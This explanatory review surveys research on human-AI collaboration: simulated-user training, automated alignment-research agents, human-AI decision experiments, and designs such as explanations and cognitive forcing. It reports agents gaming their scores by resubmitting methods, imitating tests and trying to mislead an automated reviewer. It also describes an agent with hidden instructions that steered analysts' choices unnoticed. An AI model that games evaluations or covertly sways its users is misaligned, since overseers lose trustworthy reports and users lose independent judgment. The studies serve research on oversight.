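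The user study is better evidence that people benefit from CollabLLM. Shirley Wu and colleagues paid 201 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to write a blog post, story or personal statement with one of three assistants, assigned at random. Those who used CollabLLM were 17.6% more satisfied and took 10.4% less time than those with the original model. About 57% gave their document at least nine out of ten, compared with 39% for the original model. But the writers rated their own documents, and no independent reader assessed them. Everyone also had to continue for at least eight turns, which suits an assistant built for long conversations and may irritate people who were satisfied after two.

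Users may also find that such a model asks too many questions. In a separate test with questions about short texts, CollabLLM asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions, compared with 16% for the original model. But it also did so on 28% of clear questions, compared with 10% for the original and 4% for GPT-4o. If 100 of every 1,000 questions were ambiguous, CollabLLM would ask 37 more useful clarifying questions than the original model and about 160 more needless ones. The extra questions might be worthwhile before a week of work on a report, but not for someone checking a train time. CollabLLM had been trained on programming conversations and not on this task, so training on this task might improve its results.

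Companies now advertise models that decide when to consult the user. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model fills in routine gaps by itself and "asks focused questions when the answer could change the outcome". It can keep working on other parts of a task while it waits for an answer, but it waits for the user before making consequential decisions. OpenAI is describing its own product, and Mowshowitz found the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, poor at working out what users wanted.

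CollabLLM's aim is human-centred in the sense most definitions share, since it trains the model to improve what the user gets out of the conversation. But no humans took part in the training. A language model played the user, programs and AI judges gave the scores, and people were involved only in the study afterwards. If real users are less patient or less clear about their goals than the simulated ones, the training will have prepared the model poorly for them.

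### Agents as alignment researchers

Models have also begun to do some of the work of the researchers who design the training. Much of this work concerns alignment, or getting AI systems to behave as their developers and users intend. In *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) built an agent that, with little human help, reduced problems such as sycophancy and political bias in language models. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, nine agents looked for ways to train a model without correct labels. After 800 combined hours of work, at a cost of about $18,000, their best method closed 97% of the performance gap between the starting point and a model trained on the correct labels.

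*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) is a larger study covering ten problems, including deception, privacy violations and jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into answering harmful requests). For each problem, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read earlier research, propose a training method, write it up, and train a small open model for about half an hour. A separate program scored the result on three to five tests, and the agents could see each other's methods and scores. The score was zero if any test showed no improvement, so an agent could not succeed by improving results on only the easiest test.

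The best methods reduced all ten problems, including on a test the agents had never seen, and still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Their success varied widely. An earlier version of the paper, titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* before "reliably" was dropped (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), reports that the best method closed 26% of the gap to a perfect score for sycophancy and 96% for reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in how its success is measured.

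Chen and colleagues also paid 28 experienced safety researchers to spend up to eight hours each developing a method. The researchers proposed 30 ideas for seven of the problems, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. On jailbreaks, the agents closed 67% of the gap and the best human idea closed 10%. The agents took an average of 6.4 hours to pull ahead. Each agent cost about $4 an hour, while each researcher earned $150 an hour. But the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. A researcher with a graphics processor and two days might have done much better. The comparison does show that cheap, repeated trials can replace a good deal of expertise when a test gives a quick and fairly trustworthy score.

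Starting from a researcher's idea didn't help the agents either. They did about as well in 30 runs that began this way as in 30 runs where they chose their own idea. The agents may have been drawing on the same literature as the researchers. When they worked on sycophancy, 98% of their methods were variations on one published approach.

A monitoring system flagged cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance, but ten involved training data that imitated the tests, and eight involved an attempt to mislead the automated reviewer. None of the reported methods came from a flagged attempt. The true rate could be higher, because the monitor that confirmed the cheating was the same model as the agents. Chen and colleagues also note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

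In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, Sonnet had closed 65% of the safety gap with about 2,400 examples. The released Opus 4.8, which went through Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%. The comparison favours Sonnet because both figures come from the audit it had been trying to improve results on.

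People still chose the ten problems and the tests. An agent has no goal to work towards until someone has noticed a problem and found a way to measure it. Chen and colleagues list unknown and rare failures among the main weaknesses of their approach. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) similarly argues that AI can take over tasks with a score that anyone can check, while people decide which scores are worth raising.

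### Judging which research is worth doing

If models could make that decision well, people would lose one of their last distinctive roles in training. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested part of this ability. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for AI safety research. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from one to five, discussed them in pairs and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher scored at least two points apart with strong confidence. A model has to pick the proposal that this researcher preferred.

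The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the researcher 60% of the time, and the worst about 41%. Other researchers agreed an estimated 77% of the time. Random guessing on 92 pairs would usually score between 40% and 60%, so Fable 5 barely did better than chance, and chance could explain all the other models' scores.

Models made one mistake that may be fairly easy to fix. They gave too much weight to how well each proposal answered its question, even though the instructions told the judges not to weigh this heavily. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on pairs that shared a question, but there were only 18 such pairs.

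The researchers also often disagreed with one another. Before discussion, a researcher's preference between two proposals matched that of others only 53% of the time. Discussion did not raise agreement overall, which was 49% afterwards, but among strongly confident preferences agreement rose from 59% to 68%. According to Anthropic's summary, the team used cases where people agree because the right answer is otherwise unclear. This makes the test cleaner but leaves out most of the decisions that a research manager finds difficult. The test also measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong about which project would succeed. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* estimated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that the models had little room to reason and no web search. Both the researchers and the models might have judged better with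 more time.

Models do much better once somebody has chosen the question. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave 20 models and 24 human experts eight open-ended AI research problems. The models designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent ran the experiments. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much computing as the best expert attempt to reach the same score, though the uncertainty is large and the advantage could be anywhere from 1.15 to 4.4 times. Each of the model's attempts cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's.

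Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found a similar split in political science. The newest models designed better studies than those one leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, had six models write more than 90,000 research proposals from the literature available in 2025, then compared them with what researchers published in 2026. The models anticipated the broad directions but did far worse on specific approaches. This comparison may underrate the models, because it counts an original idea as a miss if nobody else had it. Carrying out both the models' and the experts' choices would be a fairer test, but it would take months and cost far more than collecting opinions.

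## Experiments on how well people decide with AI help

At work, a person usually sees the model's answer before deciding, whereas in the experiments on research judgement the people and the models made their choices separately. Experimenters test whether seeing the answer helps by comparing three scores on the same cases: people alone, the AI alone, and people with the AI.

Ethan Goh and colleagues tested whether OpenAI's GPT-4 helps doctors diagnose patients in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024). They gave 50 doctors an hour to work through written cases. All the doctors could use their usual reference works, and a randomly chosen half could also use GPT-4. The doctors earned points for plausible diagnoses, for the evidence they gave and for sensible next steps. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that chance could easily explain.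 GPT-4 alone, using a prompt the researchers had written, scored about 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. This suggests that GPT-4 could have helped the doctors much more than it did. Had the researchers not tested it alone, they might have concluded that it was little use for diagnosis.

### Hedges' g

Experiments measure performance in different units, such as the percentage of correct diagnoses, marks for an essay or minutes to finish a task. To combine them, researchers convert each result to an effect size. A common one is Hedges' g:

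*g = (average score with AI − average score without it) ÷ standard deviation × small-sample correction*

The standard deviation measures how much individual scores typically differ from the average. The correction matters only in small experiments. With ten people in each group, it reduces the result by about 4%.

If people alone average 70 points on a test, people with AI average 75, and the standard deviation is ten points, then g is about 0.5, which researchers conventionally call a medium effect. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI does better than about 69% of people without it. A negative g means people did worse with AI. Researchers reverse the sign for measures where lower is better, such as errors or minutes taken.

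This conversion loses some information. A gain of five points among people who typically differ by ten has the same g as a gain of half a point among people who typically differ by one. So a hospital manager can't tell from g alone how many more patients would get the right diagnosis.

### Two meta-analyses

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In October 2026, the same three researchers released an update that covers only generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, had AI agents find the papers, read them and extract the numbers, and the agents will repeat the search as new experiments appear. Hardly any experiments are in both meta-analyses, but the results are similar:

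| | 2024 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Type of AI | Mostly not generative | Generative only |
| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| People with AI against people alone | g = 0.64 | g = 0.53 |
| People with AI against the better of people alone and AI alone | g = −0.23 | g = −0.35 |
| Effect sizes in the last comparison | 370 | 171 |

On average, both meta-analyses found augmentation but not synergy. The loss compared with whichever did better alone, people or AI, looks larger in 2026, but the margins of error overlap (−0.39 to −0.07 in 2024, and −0.52 to −0.18 in 2026), so we can't conclude that the problem has got worse. The 2026 figures for gain and loss also come from different sets of experiments. The gain over people alone is based on 1,955 effect sizes, but researchers had tested the AI by itself in only 171 of these comparisons.

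The results behind the 2024 average differed greatly depending on whether people or the AI were more accurate alone. When people were more accurate, the combination did better than people alone (g = 0.46), but when the AI was more accurate, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues cite a research team that used the same design and the same kind of participants for several tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was still worse than the AI alone. With photographs of birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI.

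Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust their own judgement over the machine's. Another explanation follows from the break-even condition. When the AI makes fewer errors, people have fewer to correct, so it takes fewer wrong overrides to cancel the benefit. Both explanations could be true, and neither meta-analysis can separate them.

The results of the 2024 analysis also varied by type of task. When people chose between fixed options, combining them with AI produced a loss (g = −0.27). When they created something, such as a text or an image, the average effect was positive (g = 0.19), but it was based on only 34 effect sizes and could have been zero. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore thought generative AI might be a promising route to synergy. The 2026 average, which covers only generative AI, gives that idea little support, although it mixes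 creative tasks with decisions.

The most useful new finding in 2026 is that augmentation and synergy were both greater where people and AI divided the work. In almost all the earlier experiments, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then made the final choice. Only three experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis gave them separate parts of the task in advance, but the update found more. It also found larger gains over people alone where the AI was stronger than the person, where it explained its answers, and where the participants were not crowdworkers (people paid to do small jobs online).

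Vaccaro and colleagues describe these comparisons as exploratory. Researchers who divide a task between a person and an AI may also choose different tasks or recruit more skilled people, and readers can't tell from the meta-analysis which of these produced the gain. The experiments varied so much that the average is a poor guide to any particular use. Small experiments also tended to report larger gains over people alone, a pattern that can arise when researchers don't publish disappointing results. The agents narrowed 15,495 records to 420 papers, and the researchers checked a sample of 30 at each stage. They call this a "sanity check" and acknowledge that a second AI they used to check the first might make the same mistakes.

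Requiring papers to be peer-reviewed makes the data more trustworthy but also older. Review can take a year or more, so many of the experiments probably used models that companies have since replaced.

### The better of the two as a yardstick

A person and an AI working together can be useful even if they don't outperform the better of the two working alone. If the law requires a doctor to make the diagnosis, a hospital can't use the AI alone, so it needs to know whether the doctor does better with the AI's help. Vaccaro and colleagues accept this, and also note that their 2024 analysis excludes tasks that people or AI can't do alone. A manager may also have to choose before anyone knows whether the person or the AI is better, which experimenters learn only after scoring the results.

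Comparing a human-AI combination with whichever scored higher alone also introduces a statistical bias. Suppose people and an AI both truly get 75% of cases right, but each measured score is typically off by three points. The higher of the two measured scores will average about 76.7%, so a combination that also truly gets 75% will look worse on average. For scores based on groups of 50 people, this bias could lower g by up to 0.08. That is a noticeable part of the −0.23 from 2024 but much smaller than the −0.54 found where AI was clearly ahead.

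The standard is still right for an employer who could legally use the AI alone, knows it is more accurate and doesn't need a person to be accountable for the decisions.

### Analysts and an agent with assigned opinions

Experts also make many choices that have no single right answer. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that experts who hand work to an agent still make the decisions that matter. To test it, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin ran a randomised trial with 50 analysts experienced in working out causes from data (*Who’s Aligned to Whom?*).

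Each analyst used Claude Code to evaluate an advisory service at a fictional farming cooperative. About 40% of members had signed up for it. The board wanted to offer the service to all farms if it raised productivity by about 3–4% and to stop it otherwise, but had not defined productivity. The analysts had to make four technical decisions, each with two defensible options. Any of these decisions could change the estimated benefit by several percentage points, enough to change the analyst's recommendation.

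For each decision, a virtual coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. Hidden instructions told it to make the best honest case for that option. It could not invent data or hide unfavourable results, and it could change its mind if the data clearly contradicted it. The analysts didn't know about any of this. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists the options, and the Chinese technology outlet behind 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026) gives the agreement rate for each decision:

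| Decision | Options | Analysts who chose the agent's option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare, or yield for each dollar of operating costs | 92% |
| Weight of each farm | Equal, or according to production | 90% |
| Method of comparison | Changes over time in enrolled and other farms, or a direct comparison with statistical adjustment | 82% |
| Farms to assess | Enrolled farms, or all members | 81% |

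The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time. Because a coin flip set that option, they would have matched it about half the time if the agent had had no influence. The agent's opinion determined the choice in an estimated 72% of cases, with an uncertainty range of 60% to 83%. If the agent had no effect on the other 28%, the analysts would match it by chance in half of those, which brings the total to 86%.

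Many analysts probably had no opinion before the agent gave its own. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a report in the German technology press, the agent gave its view before the analyst had taken a position in 77% of decisions. In 39%, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. But in 38 cases an analyst had stated a preference first, and 60% of them switched when the agent disagreed, compared with 6% when it agreed. One analyst spent more than 40 minutes reading the background material and writing a plan. The agent then argued against two of the choices in it, and the analyst replied, "Okay, let use you recomendation".

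The agent had less direct influence on the final recommendation. When it favoured offering the service to everyone, 54% of analysts recommended this, compared with 36% when it favoured stopping. In the preregistered analysis, this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.069). By that stage, analysts had an estimate to compare with the board's threshold, which left less room for persuasion, but the agent had already influenced that estimate. In a further analysis that wasn't preregistered, the coin flips for the four technical decisions alone correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to expand or stop the service, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation.

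Afterwards, the analysts explained each choice without access to their conversations with the agent. Of the 50, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes nearly word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Just over half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Analysts who had followed the agent on all four technical decisions were about as confident (71 out of 100) as those who had not (73).

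Several news reports took this to mean that the analysts mistook the agent's ideas for their own. The evidence for that is weaker than the evidence that they followed the agent. The questionnaire asked why they had chosen one option over the other, and someone convinced by an argument can honestly give it as their reason. Most of the analysts also remembered their decisions accurately. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether the analysts were persuaded or simply went along. But an employer who reads such an explanation, or asks staff how much they relied on AI, will learn little about the agent's influence, as Turner also argues.

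Following the agent was not overreliance in the strict sense, because neither option was wrong. The risk arises when many people use the same agent. In the trial, coin flips decided the agent's opinions, so it pushed different analysts in different directions. Without assigned opinions, it chose the same five options in 91% of test runs. Fifty analysts using it that way might therefore write similar reports, and a reader could mistake their agreement for independent confirmation.

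The researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had started. Registration is meant to stop researchers from choosing whichever analysis gives the result they want, and registering late weakens that protection. The delay hardly affects the main finding, since no reasonable choice of analysis would make a 72-point effect disappear. The 82% figure deserves more caution because it came from an analysis that was not in the plan.

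How far the result applies to ordinary work is less certain. The agent was instructed to argue for one side, which agents normally have no reason to do so consistently. The trial used only one task, with synthetic data, and the analysts knew the methods but not farming. Nearly a third had at most two years' experience of analysis. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), another Chinese press report, adds that neither experience nor education nor trust in AI reliably reduced the agent's influence. With 50 people, though, the trial could have missed a moderate difference between beginners and veterans.

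Another 11 analysts did the task without the agent. Reviewers who didn't know which analysts had used it found serious errors of method or coding in six of these 11 reports, but in only three of the 50 others. Chance would rarely produce such a large difference. The median time was 90 minutes without the agent and 65 with it. But by 新智元's account, the 11 analysts had chosen to work without AI, so they may also have differed from the others in skill or effort. The comparison therefore gives some reason to think the agent prevented mistakes, but it can't show how many, or whether the analysts improved on what the agent would have produced alone.

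### Doctors and wrong advice

When a task has a correct answer, experimenters can show people a wrong suggestion and count how many follow it. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues did this with 27 radiologists in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). The radiologists sorted breast X-rays into standard risk categories after seeing a suggestion that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust them, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

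When the AI suggested the correct category, radiologists at every level of experience chose it about 80% of the time. When the suggestion was wrong, the least experienced radiologists chose the correct category 20% of the time and the most experienced 46%. All of them had the X-ray in front of them, so the drop in accuracy is a case of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions.

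Language models can mislead doctors in the same way. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues reported in 2025 on 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. The doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. These doctors scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for the others. If the whole difference came from the three altered cases, the wrong advice lowered scores on them by more than 20 percentage points. The training evidently didn't protect the doctors, though without an untrained group we can't tell whether it helped a little.

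People may follow wrong advice because it comes from a machine, or because they tend to follow advice from any source. Susanne Gaube and colleagues tested this in *Do as AI say* (2021) by giving 265 doctors written advice about chest X-rays. Human experts wrote all of it, but the researchers labelled some as AI-generated. Radiologists rated the same advice lower in quality when it was labelled as AI-generated, while doctors with less training in reading X-rays did not. Wrong advice made both groups less accurate, whichever label it had.

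Other experiments have found that doctors give AI too little weight. DIW Berlin's *KI-Diagnose überzeugt Hausärzt\*innen weniger als ein gleichwertiger Schnelltest* (September 2026) reported an experiment in which 372 Danish general practitioners estimated the risk that a patient had a urinary tract infection. An AI diagnosis changed their estimates less than an equally informative rapid test did. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues found that access to an AI's predictions did not make 180 radiologists more accurate on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight compared with their own readings. They also treated the predictions as an independent second opinion, although both were based on the same image.

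A doctor can give AI too little weight and still be misled by it. Suppose a GP thinks a patient has a 40% chance of an infection. An AI that is right 80% of the time, whether or not the patient is infected, then reports an infection. The GP should now put the chance at about 73%. If she distrusts the AI and goes only to 55%, she is underrelying on it. But if she treats every patient whose chance is above 50%, she will still prescribe an antibiotic, which the patient won't need if the AI is wrong. She would therefore appear too trusting in an experiment that contains only wrong advice, and too sceptical in one that measures how far her estimate moved.

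### Members of the public and medical chatbots

Patients often don't know, as doctors do, which facts matter to a diagnosis, and this can make a chatbot much less useful to them than its own test scores suggest. Andrew Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford studied this in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025). They gave 1,298 people in Britain written scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache on a night out, and asked what might be wrong and what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three language models, chosen at random, while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine.

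When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models identified a relevant condition in 95% of cases and the right course of action in 56%. People using the same models identified a relevant condition in less than 35% of cases and the right course of action in less than 45%. They did no better than the control group on either measure.

In the conversations, many participants left out details that a doctor would have asked about. The models' answers often included a relevant condition, but usually among several others, and people didn't know which to pick. Small differences in wording could also change the advice. Two people described much the same symptoms of bleeding around the brain, but one received advice from a model to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

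Bean's team also replaced the participants with language models playing patients. These simulated patients did better than the human participants, and their results poorly predicted which chatbot would work well with people. Developers who train or test a chatbot with simulated users, as CollabLLM's developers did, could miss the failures that occur with real users.

The participants weren't ill, so they may have tried less hard than someone in pain. The models, which included GPT-4o and Llama 3, are also several generations old, and a newer one that asks good questions might get more information from a patient. That gain would come from better conversation, since the old models already had ample medical knowledge for these scenarios. They scored 95% when tested without users but gave users no benefit, so a higher score on that kind of test is not by itself evidence that patients will benefit.

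### Pooling independent diagnoses

In most of these experiments, the person saw the AI's answer before giving a final one. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (2025), Nikolas Zöller and colleagues instead kept the doctors' answers separate from the AI's and combined them afterwards. They used 2,133 written cases from an online platform where doctors practise diagnosis, for which doctors had submitted more than 40,000 ranked lists of possible diagnoses. Five language models produced lists for the same cases. A program then matched different names for the same disease and added up the votes for each diagnosis, giving more weight to higher rankings.

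Groups of models did better than most individual doctors. Mixed groups of doctors and models did better than single doctors, groups of doctors, single models and groups of models. The researchers attribute this to doctors and models making different kinds of errors. When the models missed a diagnosis, the doctors often listed it, and vice versa.

It matters that nobody saw anyone else's answer. Suppose three judges each have an 80% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and their errors are independent. A majority vote will be right about 90% of the time. If two of them copy the third, the vote will be right only 80% of the time, because there is only one judgement. A doctor who starts from the AI's diagnosis is partly copying it, so her agreement is weaker evidence than if she had reached the same diagnosis separately.

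Pooling judgments works better on open-ended questions, such as "What is the disease?", because there are many possible wrong answers. Suppose three judges are each right half the time and never make the same mistake. Choosing their most common answer, and breaking ties at random, gives the right one 62.5% of the time. On a yes-or-no question, the same method would be right only 50% of the time, because judges who are wrong must all give the same answer.

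People who revise an AI's advice sometimes override a right answer. Pooling also takes away their power to do this, because a formula decides how much each opinion counts and gives a doctor no extra weight for being stubborn or tired. But the formula can't use her reasons either. If she sees that a model has misread a blood test, she can correct the error when she revises its answer, whereas in a pool her vote is one among several. A formula that works for diagnosis could also fail where people and models make the same mistakes, as they mostly did on ForecastBench's forecasting questions.

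Pooling requires each doctor to work through the whole case before seeing the AI's answer, so the hospital saves none of their time. The five models in the study date from 2023 and early 2024. A current model makes fewer errors for doctors to correct, and only a new comparison would show whether doctors' knowledge still adds enough to make pooling useful. Researchers could also use the same cases to measure how much of the gain is due to independence, by randomly assigning some doctors to diagnose first and others to revise the model's list.

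### Effects too slow or too rare for the laboratory

Most of these tasks took about an hour or less, which is too short for people to lose skills or become complacent, as they might after months of good advice. Participants rarely learned which of their answers were wrong, so they had little chance to discover where the AI tends to fail. These experiments can therefore overestimate or underestimate how well people would oversee an AI after a year of using it.

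Planted errors are also far more common than real ones. The radiologists received wrong suggestions in 30% of the later cases, and the doctors in Pakistan in half of theirs. Experimenters have little choice, because if 200 people each judged 50 cases with an AI that is wrong once in 1,000, the experiment would contain only about ten errors. But as with the students who directed simulated air traffic, the results provide little evidence about how people oversee a very accurate system.

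Vaccaro and colleagues add that researchers choose which tasks and arrangements to study, and these may not resemble how people use AI outside the laboratory. In written medical cases, for example, somebody has already decided which questions to ask the patient, which tests to order and which findings to write down. A model that does well on such a case without a doctor is still using information that a doctor collected, and the "AI alone" score does not account for that work.

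## Experiments on designs meant to improve human judgement

Advocates of human-centred AI expect better interfaces or procedures to help people make better decisions with AI. A design can make people more or less willing to accept an AI's answers, or it can help them tell right answers from wrong ones. By the break-even arithmetic, extra caution alone can make the results worse when the AI is usually right.

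### Explanations

An AI's explanations are meant to help users spot faulty reasoning and reject wrong answers. Early experiments seemed to support this, because people who saw an AI's explanations made better decisions than people without AI. But Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, pointed out that the AI in those experiments was more accurate than the people. In one experiment, people working alone correctly classified 51% of hotel reviews as real or fake, the AI 87%, and people with the AI 75%. Anything that made people agree with the AI more often would have raised their score, whether or not they understood the explanations.

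Bansal's team therefore chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Groups of about 100 online workers judged whether 50 beer or book reviews were positive, or answered 20 logic questions from a law school entrance test. Everyone who had AI help saw its recommendation and confidence, and some also saw an explanation, such as highlighted phrases in the review. On the beer reviews, people alone scored 82% and the AI 84%. People who saw only the recommendation and confidence scored 89%, and those who also saw an explanation scored 88%. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's advice whether it was right or wrong, and the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. Explanations that one of the researchers prepared by hand did not significantly improve accuracy either.

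*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect for fluent explanations from a language model. In the experiment, 320 people read short profiles and predicted whether a student would pass a course or whether a person's income was above a threshold. All saw a prediction by OpenAI's GPT-4o, and three-quarters also saw a paragraph from the model supporting the prediction. People followed the model's predictions more often when given a neutral explanation, but they were no more accurate. In a further analysis, their reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as their reliance on right ones.

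### Explanations that people can check

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only if it helps people verify the answer. For example, finding the way out of a maze can take minutes, but anyone can trace a route that an AI has drawn and see whether it runs into a wall. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) used mazes in five experiments with 731 people. According to a summary of their results in *AI Watchdog* (2026), explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the task.

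The participants in Marusich's experiment had no comparable check. They could not determine from a student's profile whether the student had passed, so a good argument from the model for "fail" was only weak evidence that the student had failed.

Better models may not solve this problem. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) asked 19 students to judge whether a model's answers to mathematics problems were right. The students were correct 84% of the time when they saw only the answer and 81% when they also saw the model's working. The study then compared models using AI raters in place of people, and found that the working of more accurate models was generally no easier to check and often harder. Training on preferences seemed to contribute. When the raters reconsidered wrong answers to school arithmetic problems that they had at first accepted, they rejected 72%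 after seeing the working of a small model without preference training, and 60% after seeing the working of the same model with it. Rewording the explanations did not help the raters, but they did better when the explanations included outside information, such as a comparison with the model's other attempts at the problem or the result of a fact-check.

*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that people's trust in a model's reasoning depended mostly on whether they agreed with its answer, even when the reasoning was flawed.

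A designer can instead show people the evidence and let them draw the conclusion. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, had 162 people check 15 facts that an AI had supposedly extracted from articles about endangered animals. About 30% of the facts were wrong. One group could open the whole article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third saw an explanation from a language model. The group averages imply roughly these rates:

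| What people saw | Time per answer | Wrong answers caught | Right answers rejected | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole article | 46 seconds | 74% | 9% | 86% |
| Three paragraphs | 33 seconds | 81% | 16% | 83% |
| AI explanation | 25 seconds | 40% | 2% | 81% |

The differences in overall accuracy could be due to chance, but the difference in errors caught was too large for that. People with the AI explanation missed more than half of the errors and were just as confident as the others. If the AI had been wrong only 5% of the time and the groups had kept the same habits, those with the explanation would have scored about 95%, more than either other group, but they could have got the same score by accepting every AI answer.

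The comparison is somewhat biased against explanations. Irons and colleagues told participants that a different AI would assess whether each answer was correct, but they had instructed it to justify the answer. The participants who saw the explanation also could not open the article.

In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 participants decided whether to use an AI's verdict on a disputed claim or do more research. All of them could open the two documents behind the verdict, and they named these documents as their most useful source of information, whether or not they also saw an explanation. According to a later summary in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the explanations did not increase overreliance, and people often used the evidence to identify misleading explanations. This suggests that persuasive explanations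 do less harm when the evidence is easy to open, though the participants had only eight claims to assess and up to five minutes for each.

### Cognitive forcing

An explanation of an AI's advice helps only people who read it closely. Cognitive forcing procedures interrupt quick acceptance of the advice and make people think about the case, for example by having them answer before they see the advice.

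Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested ways to make people think before accepting an AI's advice. Their 199 participants looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI recommended replacements and was right about 75% of the time. When it was wrong, it had overlooked the main source of carbohydrates, which was visible in the photograph. Some people saw the advice and an explanation immediately. Others saw the advice only after answering on their own, waiting 30 seconds, or clicking a button.

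When the AI was wrong, people who were shown its advice straight away picked the right ingredient to remove 8% of the time, compared with 27% for people with forcing and 49% for people without AI. Forcing therefore reduced the harm from wrong advice by less than half. Over all the meals, people did about equally well with forcing (57%) and without it (56%). Since people with forcing did much better when the AI was wrong, they must have done about five percentage points worse when it was right.

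*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, which Nadine Schlicker and colleagues published in November 2026, found no benefit from forcing people to record their own answer before seeing an AI's advice. The 48 participants, whom the paper calls physicians, included 18 final-year medical students. Each classified 40 heartbeat recordings as normal or abnormal. Half had to record their own answer before seeing the AI's advice, and the other half saw the advice first. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in testing, then reduced its accuracy from 90% in the first ten recordings to 60%, 50% and finally zero. In the last ten, the pictures of the sound on the screen did not match the recording either. Few participants noticed that the AI was becoming less reliable.

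The average score fell from 81% in the first ten recordings to 58% in the last ten. Participants who answered before seeing the AI's advice gave equally accurate initial answers throughout, but often changed them to match the AI. In the last ten recordings, every such change replaced a right answer with a wrong one. These participants averaged 52% on those ten, compared with 65% for those who saw the advice first. Each group had only 24 people and scores varied widely, so the gap is weak evidence that forcing does harm, but the experiment gives no sign that it helped. Asked directly whether the system had changed, 18 of the 48 participants said it had become less reliable.

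Participants became less confident in their first answers, although these were no less accurate, and their confidence fell before their trust in the AI did. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that participants doubted themselves before they doubted a system with a reported accuracy of 96%. Forcing made them form their own opinion but gave them no further evidence about whether they or the AI was right. Buçinca's participants could look at the photograph again and see the bread that the AI had missed, whereas a faint heart murmur is much harder to confirm. This could explain why forcing helped in Buçinca's experiment but failed in this one, although the tasks differed in many other ways. Three kinds of forcing also failed with 373 people who assessed psychiatric patients' risk of violence, according to *AI Watchdog*.

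### Asking for the doctor's view first

Doctors seem to defer more to an AI when they see its answer first. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports this effect in both physicians and laypeople. Whether the effect is harmful depends on how accurate the AI is.

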